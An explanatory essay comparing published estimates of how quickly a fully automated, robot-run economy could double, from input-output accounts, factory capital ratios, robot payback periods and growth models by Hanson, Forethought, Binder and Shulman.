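# Why estimates of how fast an automated economy could double range from weeks to years

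## What does it mean for an automated economy to double?

In an automated economy, machines and artificial intelligence (AI) do all the work of producing goods, including making more machines. No such economy exists, but economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate how fast one would grow. They usually give the answer as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Published estimates range from days to several years. Some authors call this kind of growth an industrial explosion, because automated factories would build more automated factories.

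Most economists don't expect growth anywhere near this fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a technical study based on American industry accounts, contrasts their forecasts of a few extra percentage points of growth with the far faster growth expected by writers closer to AI development, including Carl Shulman (2023) and Davidson and Hadshar (2025). The figures are hard to compare because some authors count robots while others count goods or GDP, and some may be estimating an upper limit while others are making a forecast.

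### Why workers limit growth today

Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories can make about twice as much. Economists call this constant returns to scale, and few dispute it. Today, however, a society can turn extra output into more machines but not into more workers, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours explains in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

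*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a standard equation for output, Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where L is the number of workers, K is physical capital (the machines, buildings, vehicles and infrastructure used in production) and A is the level of technology. If K doubles while L and A stay fixed, output rises by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. If K doubles again, output per unit of capital falls to 38% of its starting level.

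Investors therefore stop well short of that point. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, says Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because new factories would have nobody to staff them. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), calling human time and attention the economy's one permanent shortage. Wages directly account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

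Machines that could do everything workers do would remove the shortage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost, and an AGI controlling a robot would be a worker that a factory can build. Investment would then increase L as well as K. Doubling both doubles output, since 2^0.7 × 2^0.3 = 2, and the larger output can pay for the next doubling. This can continue without new inventions, but it assumes full automation, meaning that no task in the production chain needs a human worker.

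### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows continuously at rate g is e^(gT) times as large after T years. Setting that equal to 2 gives

T = 0.693 / g

At 3% a year, roughly the long-run pace of the world economy, the doubling time is 23 years. At 30% a year, the formula gives 2.3 years if the 30% is a continuous rate. In official statistics, 30% growth means that output at the end of the year is 1.3 times what it was at the start, which corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.262 and a doubling time of 2.6 years. At a continuous rate of 0.8 per year, a typical figure in the input-output studies, the doubling time is 0.87 years, a little over ten months, and output after a full year is 2.2 times as large. The difference between the two conventions is negligible at 3% and large at 80%, so it matters which one an author uses.

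The 30% figure is also this literature's threshold for explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu define as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than that amount. An economy that doubled every two and a half years would meet this threshold, so estimates of one year and two years both count as explosive growth. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, gives a rougher scale. If the economy now doubles every twenty years, growth ten times faster means a doubling every two years, and a hundred times faster means one every 0.2 years.

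### A one-sector model

Imagine an economy that makes a single product, machines, and suppose these machines can make more machines without help. Three numbers fix its growth rate:

growth rate = reinvestment share × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation

The reinvestment share is the fraction of output used to build new productive capacity rather than consumed. Depreciation is the fraction of existing capacity that wears out each year.

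Suppose an economy has 100 machines that together produce 80 new ones a year, while 10 wear out. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock initially grows at 70 machines a year, a growth rate of 0.7, and doubles in about one year. If they reinvest half, they add 40 machines and lose 10, so the rate is 0.3 and the doubling time is 2.3 years. If they reinvest a quarter, the rate is 0.1 and the doubling time is about seven years. If they reinvest one-eighth, the new machines only replace those that wear out, and the economy doesn't grow. Halving reinvestment more than doubles the doubling time because 10 of every 100 machines still wear out each year.

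(Some authors apply the share to what is left after replacement. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries that could each grow at 0.80 a year, one of which saves everything and the other half. After two years the first has about twice the production of the second, which is what rates of 0.8 and 0.4 would give. "Reinvesting half" therefore means something slightly milder there than in the formula above.)

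Most of the dispute concerns the middle term, yearly output per unit of capital. In today's economy it falls whenever machines multiply faster than workers, by 38% per doubling of machines using the numbers in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation. Full automation would keep it constant, but weak links or low closure would make it fall again as the stock of machines grew. Weak links are tasks that cannot be replaced by more of other tasks. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and labour that a self-reproducing industrial system supplies for itself. Either problem could make growth slow after a fast start.

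Other disagreements concern the size of the same term, output per unit of capital. Estimates of it may come from factory accounts, breeding animals or past economic eras, depending on the reference class, which is the set of cases used to make the estimate. Skilled robots raise it, and so does higher utilisation, the share of time or capacity for which equipment is producing. Costly energy and poor ores lower it because each tonne of output then needs more equipment. Construction lag, the delay between committing materials to a factory and getting output from it, has no symbol in the formula, but it has the same effect as lower output per unit of capital because part of the stock is always unfinished. New technology has the opposite effect and can make growth accelerate. If robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate roughly doubles.

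Consumption affects the doubling time by changing the share of output that is reinvested. Regulation can lower that share, keep machines out of some tasks, or delay the start. People argue much less about depreciation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests a case where machines wear out in proportion to use, and finds that running them at wartime levels lowers the growth rate by only about 2.5 percentage points.

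Growth might reach the 30% threshold with little reinvestment. Using a model that keeps workers and machines separate, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that computing hardware able to replace one worker costs about $15,000. They find that growth passes 30% a year once the economy saves a fifth of its output, an ordinary saving rate for a Western country. This result depends on their central estimate of how much computation matches a human brain. With an estimate ten times higher, they judge explosive growth unlikely at current hardware prices. Their calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

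### Robots, capital, output and GDP

In the one-sector model everything doubles together. In a real economy the quantities can move apart for years.

The number of robots is the easiest to double because it starts so low. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) measures speed by how long it takes to double the world's robots and other machines that do physical work. It estimates that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have been produced so far. Ten doublings would bring that to about 100 million, still fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. The stock of robots and yearly production can also double at different rates. By Forethought's count, the world's stock of robots last doubled over six years, whereas Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that annual production doubles about every three years on average, across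 categories that include drones and wheeled machines.

Physical capital is a stock that includes far more than robots, and some of it, such as power stations, grows slowly. Physical output is the flow of goods this capital produces each year. Binder estimates how fast physical output could double and chooses not to convert the result to GDP. GDP adds up goods and services at market prices, and if machines made everything, including more machines, the prices of goods would collapse relative to everything else. Doubling the output of goods could then produce a much smaller rise in GDP. Even at existing prices, GDP can grow much less than physical output. Manufacturing made up less than 10% of American GDP when Hanson wrote in 2008, so doubling factory output and nothing else would have added less than 10% to GDP.

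An economy growing at its maximum rate would mostly produce machinery, materials, energy and factories, so a doubling of physical output would not mean that people have twice as much to consume.

### Four questions behind the figures

Much of the input-output work estimates the Von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. This is the fastest steady rate at which a set of industries can grow using present methods of production if all output is reinvested in the best proportions. Binder's headline doubling time of about a year is based on this rate. It describes an economy that has already shifted its effort into heavy industry.

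The first doubling from today's economy would take longer, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools needed to build them are scarce. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two. The article's figure of "about a year" describes a different doubling, so it doesn't contradict the estimate of "several years".

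A third group of figures is for the shortest doubling time an automated economy could eventually reach, after technology has improved a great deal. Forethought estimates days or weeks, by analogy with how fast small animals reproduce.

Finally, an estimate can describe the growth an author actually expects, which also depends on whether full automation happens at all. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, simulate an economy in which weak links persist, and growth speeds up only slightly. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, finds that the past shifts to farming and industry each brought a huge jump in growth, and says this "weakly suggests" that another could follow. His 2008 article uses the pattern to estimate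 a doubling time of a week to a month, but its own ratios imply slower doubling, since 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks and divided by 60 is three months.

| Source | Date | What doubles | Figure | Question answered | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 1998 | World product | Days | Expected growth, held weakly | A new era repeats the jumps of past eras |
| IEEE Spectrum (Hanson) | 2008 | World economy | A week to a month | Expected growth, if the pattern holds | Growth speeds up 60- to 250-fold, as in the last two transitions |
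| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | World output (GDP) | Over 30% a year, or 2.6 years at most; odds about even | Expected growth this century | AI substitutes broadly for human labour |
| Forethought (Davidson and Hadshar) | May 2025 | Robots and similar machines | About a year in the main text, "a few years" in the appendix | Early doublings | Today's physical technology, abundant AI cognitive labour |
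| Forethought (Davidson and Hadshar) | May 2025 | Robots and similar machines | Days or weeks | Eventual limit | Technology near what physics allows |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Revised May 2026 | Physical output | 9 months to 1.2 years | Fastest steady rate | Everything reinvested; robot costs, dearer mining and energy, and building delays included |
| Binder | August 2026 | Physical output | About a year | Fastest steady rate | Everything reinvested, 2017 methods |
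| Binder | August 2026 | Physical output | 20 months | Steady rate with consumption | Half of output reinvested |
| Binder | August 2026 | Physical output | Several years | First doubling | Starts from today's economy |
| Jones and Tonetti | March 2026, preliminary | Economic output | 2.5% a year by 2075, or about 28 years | Expected growth | Automation continues its historical pattern |
| Jones and Tonetti | March 2026, preliminary | Economic output | Growth without limit around 2060 | Extreme case | The whole economy automates as the computer industry has |

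Hanson's own estimates vary with the reference class. From history, he estimated a doubling time of a week to a month. He also built a conventional growth model in 2001, which Erdil and Besiroglu report put growth after machine intelligence at around 40% a year. At that rate, the economy would double in about two years, at least twenty times as long as his historical estimate.

The estimates around one year are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks from the number of rows. Binder's article and *The AI Industrial Explosion* apply the same method to the same American accounts. Forethought relies more on a comparison of factory output with factory capital, an approach it credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting. It also uses a rougher method, based on how quickly a robot could earn back its cost, but gives it less weight.

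## Why do factory and industry accounts give about one year?

The simplest way to estimate how fast factories could multiply is to compare what they cost with what they make in a year. Forethought does this for American manufacturing. In 2022 the sector held about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and produced about $2.6 trillion of value added, which is the value of its sales minus the materials and services it bought from other industries. (The research note prints both figures in billions, a slip for trillions. Its summary table also has the ratio upside down, so that a more productive factory would appear to take longer to double.)

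At that pace the sector would need 5.4 / 2.6, or 2.1 years, to make its own value in new plant. This payback period leaves out anything the new factories produce before the full set is ready. If each factory starts work as soon as it is finished, capital grows at 2.6 / 5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in 1.4 years. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, American equipment typically depreciates by 10–20% a year and structures by 2–4%. An even mix would lose about 9% a year, which lowers the growth rate to 0.39 and lengthens the doubling time to 1.8 years.

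Forethought starts from the two-year payback and adjusts it by judgement. It allows for the time needed to build new factories and for the cost of robots, even if they cost less than workers. Factories without workers could also run day and night, and Forethought expects this gain to outweigh the cost of replacing the workers. The largest adjustment is for AI systems that run the machines and manage the firms. These might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate down to "roughly 1 year or less".

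So the factory accounts alone give a doubling time nearer two years, and an assumption about AI management brings it down to about one. The evidence for that assumption is indirect. Forethought cites studies in which the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker in the same firm, and others in which top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. Together these would give a factor of six, which Forethought cuts to between two and four because new factories are hard to build quickly. But the growth rate depends on output per machine, and a better worker may get more done in an hour without getting more out of each machine.

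The manufacturing total is also a rough stand-in for factories that make factories. It includes food and medicines along with machine tools. It leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply manufacturers, and these would have to grow too.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

Forethought's other method starts from a single humanoid robot. It assumes that robots could do every physical task as well as people, with unlimited AI systems to direct them. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Forethought then doubles its output, assuming AI would direct it as well as the most productive workers direct themselves. The robot would therefore do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

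Two corrections lengthen this. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the factory's owner spreads the cost over many years, say ten. If the robot population is to double in one year, someone must pay for a whole new set of factories within that year, so this part of the cost rises tenfold. For a two-year doubling it rises fivefold. The effect depends on the factory's share of the robot's price, which Forethought doesn't estimate. If that share is a fifth, the robot's earnings cover the higher cost after about 1.1 years. This rises to about a year and a half if the share is half, and to two years if it is the whole price.

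The other correction is for construction time. A factory now takes one to two years to build, but doubling the robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks. Forethought judges that both problems fade at a doubling time of around two years, so it raises its estimate to between one and two years. It then accounts for the savings from using AI instead of human designers and managers. If their pay is half the cost of a robot, AI would halve the doubling time, lowering the estimate to "about 1 year or less".

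This calculation values a robot's work at today's wage, which is reasonable for the first robots because they would replace people earning that wage. But a hundred million robots would compete with one another for the same jobs, and the value of an hour's work would fall. The five-month payback therefore shows why investors would rush to build robots, but it is a poor guide to how fast robots could keep multiplying afterwards. That speed depends more on the factories' output than on the wage.

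Forethought's appendix ends with a doubling time of "a few years", while the main text gives about one, and neither calculation explains the difference. Just before that conclusion, the appendix lists several reasons to expect the faster end of its range, such as human help and existing factories that could switch to making robots. One year is probably the intended figure, since Forethought later starts from it to estimate the eventual speed limit. The slower figure better fits the precedents cited in the appendix, such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have doubled roughly every two years.

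### Following the supply chain

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, wrote the AI Frontiers article on the industrial explosion and the technical study behind it, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The study includes the missing suppliers by counting the equipment at every stage of production.

In a simple example, an economy has two industries, steelworks and machine builders, and each dollar of machinery takes 50 cents of steel. A machine builder needs 50 cents of equipment for each dollar of yearly output, and a steelworks needs $1.50. Making a dollar of machinery every year therefore takes $1.25 of equipment, 50 cents at the machine builder and 75 cents at the steelworks. So $100 of equipment makes $80 of new equipment a year. If $10 wears out each year, the growth rate is 0.7 a year and the economy doubles in about a year.

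Looking only at the machine builder gives too high a growth rate because it leaves out the steelworks. The machine builder adds 50 cents of value with 50 cents of equipment, which would imply growth of 0.9 after wear. The whole economy reaches 0.7, and only if 60% of its equipment is in steelworks. With less than that, it runs short of steel, and with more, some steelworks stand idle.

The study does the same calculation for the United States, using three tables. The first is the government's input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. According to Binder, the Census Bureau asks businesses about their purchases every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis takes so long to assemble the answers that the latest detailed set covers 2017. He counts 402 industries in the table, and the study uses the 398 that appear as both an industry and a product. The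 study converts each entry into the amount of an input used per dollar of output, such as the dollars of steel in a dollar's worth of cars.

The second table gives the stock of equipment and buildings that each industry needs for a dollar of yearly output. It separates about 60 kinds of asset, including trucks, computers and warehouses, and links each kind to the industry that makes it. The study also adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power, since private firms depend on them. This raises the total stock from $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. The third table shows how much of each asset wears out every year.

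If all output goes back into production, the three tables fit together in one equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry. Ax is the goods that industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment required for every industry to grow at rate g. These three uses add up to everything the economy makes, leaving nothing for consumers or exports.

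The unknowns are the growth rate g and the proportions between the industries. Solving for them is an eigenvalue problem, which here means finding proportions that stay the same while the whole economy grows. By a standard theorem, only one solution has a positive output in every industry. Its growth rate is called the Von Neumann growth rate.

In the resulting economy, construction makes up 19.5% of output, up from 4.7% today. Machinery makes up 17.1%, up from 1.1%, and primary metals make up 6.7%, up from 0.6%. According to the study, these shares are only a rough guide because they are in current dollars and prices would shift as the economy changed.

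Input-output tables have a record of successful forecasts. Binder mentions that Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But that forecast dealt with a modest change in an economy that people still staffed. Multiplying the share of machinery by 16 takes the recipes much further from the conditions in which the government recorded them.

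The tables also have limited detail on capital. They list purchases for each of the 398 industries, but capital for only about 70 broader groups, so each industry is given its group's average. A chip factory, for example, is assumed to need the same capital per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general. If chip factories need much more, the calculation underestimates how hard it is to build more of them.

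### Working hours

A factory that runs one shift a day could make more with the same equipment if it ran three. The study therefore calculates growth at four levels of utilisation. At the current level, industries run as they do now. At full production, factories use all their machines during the hours they already staff. At the emergency level, they run around the clock, as in wartime, with stops for maintenance and cooling. The last level is a theoretical ceiling at which every machine runs all 168 hours of the week.

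The table gives the annual growth rate at each level, with the doubling time in brackets. The first column of figures assumes labour costs nothing, and the other two add the cost of robots and computing.

| Utilisation | Free labour | With robots and computing | With both at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
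| Emergency | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

Removing the limit on labour gives a doubling time of 1.1 years even at today's working hours. Longer hours shorten it further, but the estimated gain from going beyond the emergency level to the ceiling needs some caution, because the Census Bureau's survey of plant capacity covers only manufacturing. For construction, the study uses average working hours of about 40 a week, so at the ceiling, diggers and cranes would do roughly four times as much work as they do now. A good part of the gain depends on this increase, since construction is the largest industry in the fast-growing economy. Binder expects a robot economy to end up between the two levels, because robots could do repairs and tool changes faster than people but machines would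 still need to cool down.

These rates leave out worse ore, a switch away from fossil fuels, and the time it takes to build things. The study's final range of nine months to 1.2 years accounts for all three.

### The cost of robots and computing

The calculation replaces wages with robots and computers. The study assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of four full-time employees because it works around the clock. If each employee costs $70,000 a year, replacing a dollar of yearly wages for physical work takes only about 10 cents' worth of robot bodies.

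For computing, the study uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second could plausibly match a human brain. By that estimate, a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. The server costs about $425,000, including the building, cooling and power supply, which adds another 5 cents for each dollar of wages for both physical and mental work.

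At these prices, the machines that replace workers are a small part of the economy's capital. At the emergency level, these machines lower the growth rate from 0.85 to 0.79. Robot manufacturing and data centres together make up about 2% of output.

At ten times the cost they matter much more. In Binder's study, growth at the emergency level falls by about 42%, to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from about ten and a half months to a year and a half. Yet he writes in his article that a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly". He may mean that the economy would still grow far faster than any today, but the fall matters when comparing estimates of one year and two years.

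The tenfold case is also plausible. According to the study, humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a price of $300,000 is close to today's. The central figure depends on mass production lowering that price, as it did for cars, which contain similar parts. Computing is even more uncertain, because plausible estimates of how much is needed to match a brain span four orders of magnitude. Costs could also be lower, because software designed for a single task often needs far less computing than a brain would.

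### Other countries

The United States might have an unusual mix of industries, so the study repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It uses less detailed tables, with 45 industries, mostly because few countries publish more detailed ones in a comparable form. The rates for Ireland (1.14) and Britain (0.92) look wrong. Ireland's reflects multinational companies that book profits there without having the factories there, and Britain's appears to come from faulty capital data.

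The other 16 countries have growth rates between 0.39 and 0.68. The average is 0.54, which gives a doubling time of about 1.3 years. The United States also has a rate of 0.54 in the coarse tables but 0.61 in the detailed ones, which suggests that coarse tables give results about a tenth too low.

This is good evidence that the American result isn't peculiar to American industry. But rates among the 16 range from 0.39 in Germany, which specialises in building machines, to 0.68 in France. Neighbouring countries that can buy the same machines probably don't differ that much in how productively they use them. Some of the gap may come from how national statisticians value old equipment, in which case any single country's figure could be off by a similar amount. China, the world's largest manufacturer, isn't among the 18.

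### Hanson's growth model

In 2001 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, reached a similar growth rate without any factory accounts. He took a standard growth model and let computers do two things: assist human workers, as they do now, and eventually replace them. His equation for output is

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

where A is general technology, L is labour by people or intelligent machines, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Human population grows at 1.5% a year and general technology at 1%. The price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year.

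While people do all the work that needs intelligence, the model gives a growth rate of

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.043

or 4.3% a year, a doubling time of 16 years. The top line adds up the sources of progress: technology, more people and cheaper computers. Dividing by 0.48 accounts for reinvestment, since a richer economy also builds more capital and buys more computers.

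Once machines can replace people, the 0.25 that belonged to labour moves over to computers. Population growth drops out, and the falling price of computers now acts on 0.27 of the economy's inputs where it used to act on 0.02:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45

Growth of 45% a year means doubling in about 18 months. (A later review of the literature rounds the figure to about 40%.)

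Hanson calls his parameters conservative, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the three exponents are 20% larger, and general technology improves more slowly so that growth before automation stays about the same, the doubling time falls below six months. If some jobs remain exclusively human because customers want a person to serve them, and labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time rises to 27 months. Both versions assume that new capital is available instantly and never wears out, so the model omits the building delays and depreciation in Binder's study.

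Growth is this fast almost entirely because computers keep getting cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the second equation would give growth of only 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3% a year, which is no faster than before automation. If general technology also stopped improving, growth would stop, but Binder's economy would keep growing at around 0.8 a year with no technical progress.

This is because the exponents in Hanson's equation add up to 0.77, not 1, so doubling every input, including the number of intelligent machines, raises output by only 71%. Hanson chose diminishing returns to stop growth from accelerating without limit, though he notes that growth theory often favours constant or increasing returns. With constant returns, as in the input-output tables, growth can continue on existing technology.

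### How independent are these results?

*The AI Industrial Explosion* presents its result as consistent with both Hanson's model and Forethought's estimate. Hanson's work is independent of the other two, since he wrote it more than twenty years earlier and used no industrial accounts. But the agreement is partly luck, since his model and Binder's both give about 0.5 to 0.8 a year only because Hanson includes rapid progress in computing and Binder includes none. If both assumed fixed technology, they would differ by a factor of almost twenty or more.

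The two recent estimates have the opposite problem, because they share an approach and the people behind them know one another. Constantin Arnscheidt and Binder suggested the factory comparison to Forethought, and Arnscheidt also did substantial early work on the project behind *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder thanks Tom Davidson, one of Forethought's two authors, for comments. Both estimates also take their figures for output and capital from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so an error in the shared method or data would affect both. There is nothing wrong with these connections, and comments from informed colleagues probably improved both pieces. Forethought's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, gives "roughly annual doubling" as its headline but adds no new estimate.

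Even so, the two estimates agree on one year partly because each includes a speed-up that the other leaves out. At current working hours, the manufacturing ratio gives growth of about 0.39 after wear, while Binder's study gives 0.61. His figure is probably higher because he lets the economy shift towards industries that multiply quickly, such as construction, whereas the manufacturing total includes oil refineries and chemical works. Forethought makes up the difference by applying a factor of two to four for AI management. If Binder applied the same factor to his central estimate, he would get a doubling time of roughly three to five months.

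Both estimates also depend on valuing machines in today's dollars. The manufacturing ratio is directly affected because it compares the price of one mixture of goods with the price of another. The input-output calculation is less sensitive to prices. If the price of all steel doubled, the steel used and the steel produced would both double in value, and the growth rate would stay the same. Prices still matter within each industry, because a dollar of output might be spent on lathes or lawnmowers, and an economy building factories would need a different mixture from the one Americans bought in 2017.

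Another difficulty is that Binder's capital figures are net of past depreciation, so a press that has lost half its value counts as half a press, even though it may still stamp as many panels as a new one. In an economy that doubled every year, most presses would be new and would count at close to full price. The accounts may therefore understate how much capital each unit of output needs, and so overstate the growth rate. Other choices lower the estimated growth rate. The estimate assumes production methods designed around human workers, and it includes data centres' continued spending on advertising. Redesigning production for machines could make growth considerably faster.

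The agreement supports the claim that, with present-day equipment and no shortage of workers, American industry could make enough plant each year to replace what wears out and expand the total by roughly half, or somewhat more with longer hours. The OECD figures suggest that this is broadly true of other rich countries. The doubling time would be between six months and two years, depending on working hours and the cost of robots. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post sharing the interview of the same name, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, since the calculation assumes full automation and full reinvestment, and the accounts contain no evidence about either.

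## How do some writers reach months, weeks or days?

The estimate of about a year is for factories run much as Americans ran them in 2017, but with robots in place of the staff. Doubling faster requires different production methods. Methods that already exist, or once did, bring the estimate down to several months, while estimates of weeks or days depend on technology that nobody has built. Writers support these shortest estimates with economic history, the way costs fall as industries grow, and the speed at which plants and animals multiply.

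### Factories without people

Binder thinks his own one-year figure is too cautious. American firms chose their equipment when labour was expensive, interest rates were low and people had to be on site, and cheap robots would change all three conditions. In a follow-up to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he redesigns production for the new conditions without assuming any new inventions. He estimates that the economy could then double every four to eight months.

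Binder starts from a growth rate of 0.68 a year, which allows for construction delays and gives a doubling time of twelve months. Removing everything that exists only for human workers raises the rate to 0.88 and shortens the doubling time to nine and a half months. The largest saving is office space, owned or rented. He also removes staff lunches and payroll systems, and takes a tenth off the cost of vehicles and factory buildings because they would no longer need driver's cabs, locker rooms and car parks. He is more confident in this step than in the others, and it seems the safest, although he had to guess how much legal and accounting work an automated firm would still need.

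Another improvement is to run every plant as well as the best ones. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder estimates only a third of such gaps comes from things AI could supply, such as better management and software. The rest comes from location, pricing and measurement error. He also assumes half of the usable gain saves labour, which would already be cheap, so the effect on growth is modest.

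In its estimate from factory accounts, Forethought assumes that AI control of machines and firms would shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Binder reads the plant statistics as supporting a gain of 10% to 20%, which casts doubt on that estimate.

Firms could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts thirty years is a good purchase when interest rates are 5%. But an economy that doubled every year would be a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out, so for most of its life the machine would add almost nothing relative to the size of the economy. Firms would do better to build less durable machines and spend the savings on more of them. Binder finds that this change alone would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from cheaper buildings.

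Equipment can only be made so flimsy, because foundations have to bear a load and power lines need enough metal to carry their current. Binder took his limits from the AI model Claude, which estimated one for each kind of equipment from its main components. He acknowledges that no measurements support these figures.

Finally, firms could use more labour and less machinery. Binder puts the cost of robots and computing at about 8% of the wage they replace, so firms could save money by using many more robots to work each furnace or press. In his central case, half of all industries cut the machinery they need for each unit of output by more than half. The calculation depends on how readily firms swap machinery for labour when wages change. Economists have measured this for small changes in wages, and Binder applies their results to a fall of more than 90%. He warns readers not to take the numbers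 too seriously.

The four changes together give growth of 1.28 to 1.41 a year, a doubling time of about six months.

### Methods from 1947

Binder also repeated his original calculation with American input-output tables going back to 1947. The growth rate with free labour has more than halved since then. Firms spent those decades replacing workers with machinery, so each worker produced more, but each unit of output required more capital. This made sense when labour was expensive, but if robots made labour cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment might be a better choice than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery.

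Binder therefore lets industries use methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make goods that are similar enough across the years to compare. He treats each year as an island that can trade those 97 industries' goods with the other islands but must make everything else with its own methods. An aluminium smelter from 1972, for example, must use builders and lawyers from 1972. All the robots and computers come from the 2017 island. The fastest-growing combination takes most of its heavy industrial goods from the oldest islands and most of its machinery from 1987.

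| Methods allowed | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods with robots, including construction delays | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without offices and staff services | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| 2017 methods with all four changes | 1.28–1.41 | About 6 months |
| Older methods for goods measured by physical quantity, without offices and staff services | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
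| Older methods for all 97 industries, without offices and staff services, with best practice and short-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

The seven-and-a-half-month result is the more reliable of the two that use older methods, because it compares goods by quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. A tonne of steel did much the same job in 1947 as it does now. The faster result also compares machinery by its inflation-adjusted price, which may miss improvements in what the machines can do.

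Like the one-year estimate, all of these rates are for an economy that reinvests everything. Binder has not recalculated the effect of poorer ores for the redesigned economy. With those caveats, seven to nine months seems about as well supported as his original estimate of one year. An estimate of four or five months depends on several rough guesses all being right.

### Shulman's estimate

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses a rougher argument to reach a doubling time of months. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 podcast interview, he imagines AI that can control robots as skilfully as people control their hands. Converted car factories could build the first robots. The car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman estimates that the same weight of machinery would make a billion human-sized robots.

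A good industrial robot costs about $50,000. Working around the clock, it might do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work in a year, so it would pay for itself in months. Shulman points out that this is only a financial return. Like Forethought, he allows for the cost of building a new set of factories within a year, which he thinks could raise capital costs tenfold. He expects savings of a similar size from mass production, better technology and no longer having to pay for human skill. The doubling time would then start at less than a year and fall to months.

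The answer depends heavily on those savings. Suppose a robot does $250,000 of work a year and capital is its only cost. If that cost rises tenfold, from $50,000 to $500,000, the robot's work takes two years to cover it. If savings bring the cost back to $50,000, that takes about ten weeks. Shulman gives reasons to expect large savings but doesn't calculate them.

Shulman extends the argument to chips and energy in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. An AI chip that cost $30,000 and did work worth $100 an hour would pay for itself in 300 hours, or about two weeks. Expanding production quickly would make chips more expensive. TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, had about $100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 and revenue of about $70 billion, so it might have to more than double its prices to pay for a second set of plants out of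 one year's sales. Buyers could easily afford that increase because the chips would earn back their price so quickly.

Shulman notes that the best solar cells already return the energy used to make them in less than a year, and in about eight months in the sunniest places. The price of panels has fallen from around $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1. He thinks another tenfold improvement is well within physical limits, which would cut the doubling time for energy to about a month.

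But the fall he cites is in the price of panels, which can drop for reasons unrelated to the energy needed to make them. The eight-month figure also spreads the energy used to build the factory over many years of production. Shulman accepts that a fast-growing economy couldn't spread it out this way, and expects better technology to make up for it. His figure of one month is a guess about future panels, while Binder's four to eight months is for equipment that exists or used to exist.

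*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, says output could double "every few years or even months". The two figures come from different calculations. High-tech factories and power stations take one to three years to build, so for the first figure MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can copy themselves in two years and use three-quarters of their capacity to do so. The number of factories then doubles every two and a half years.

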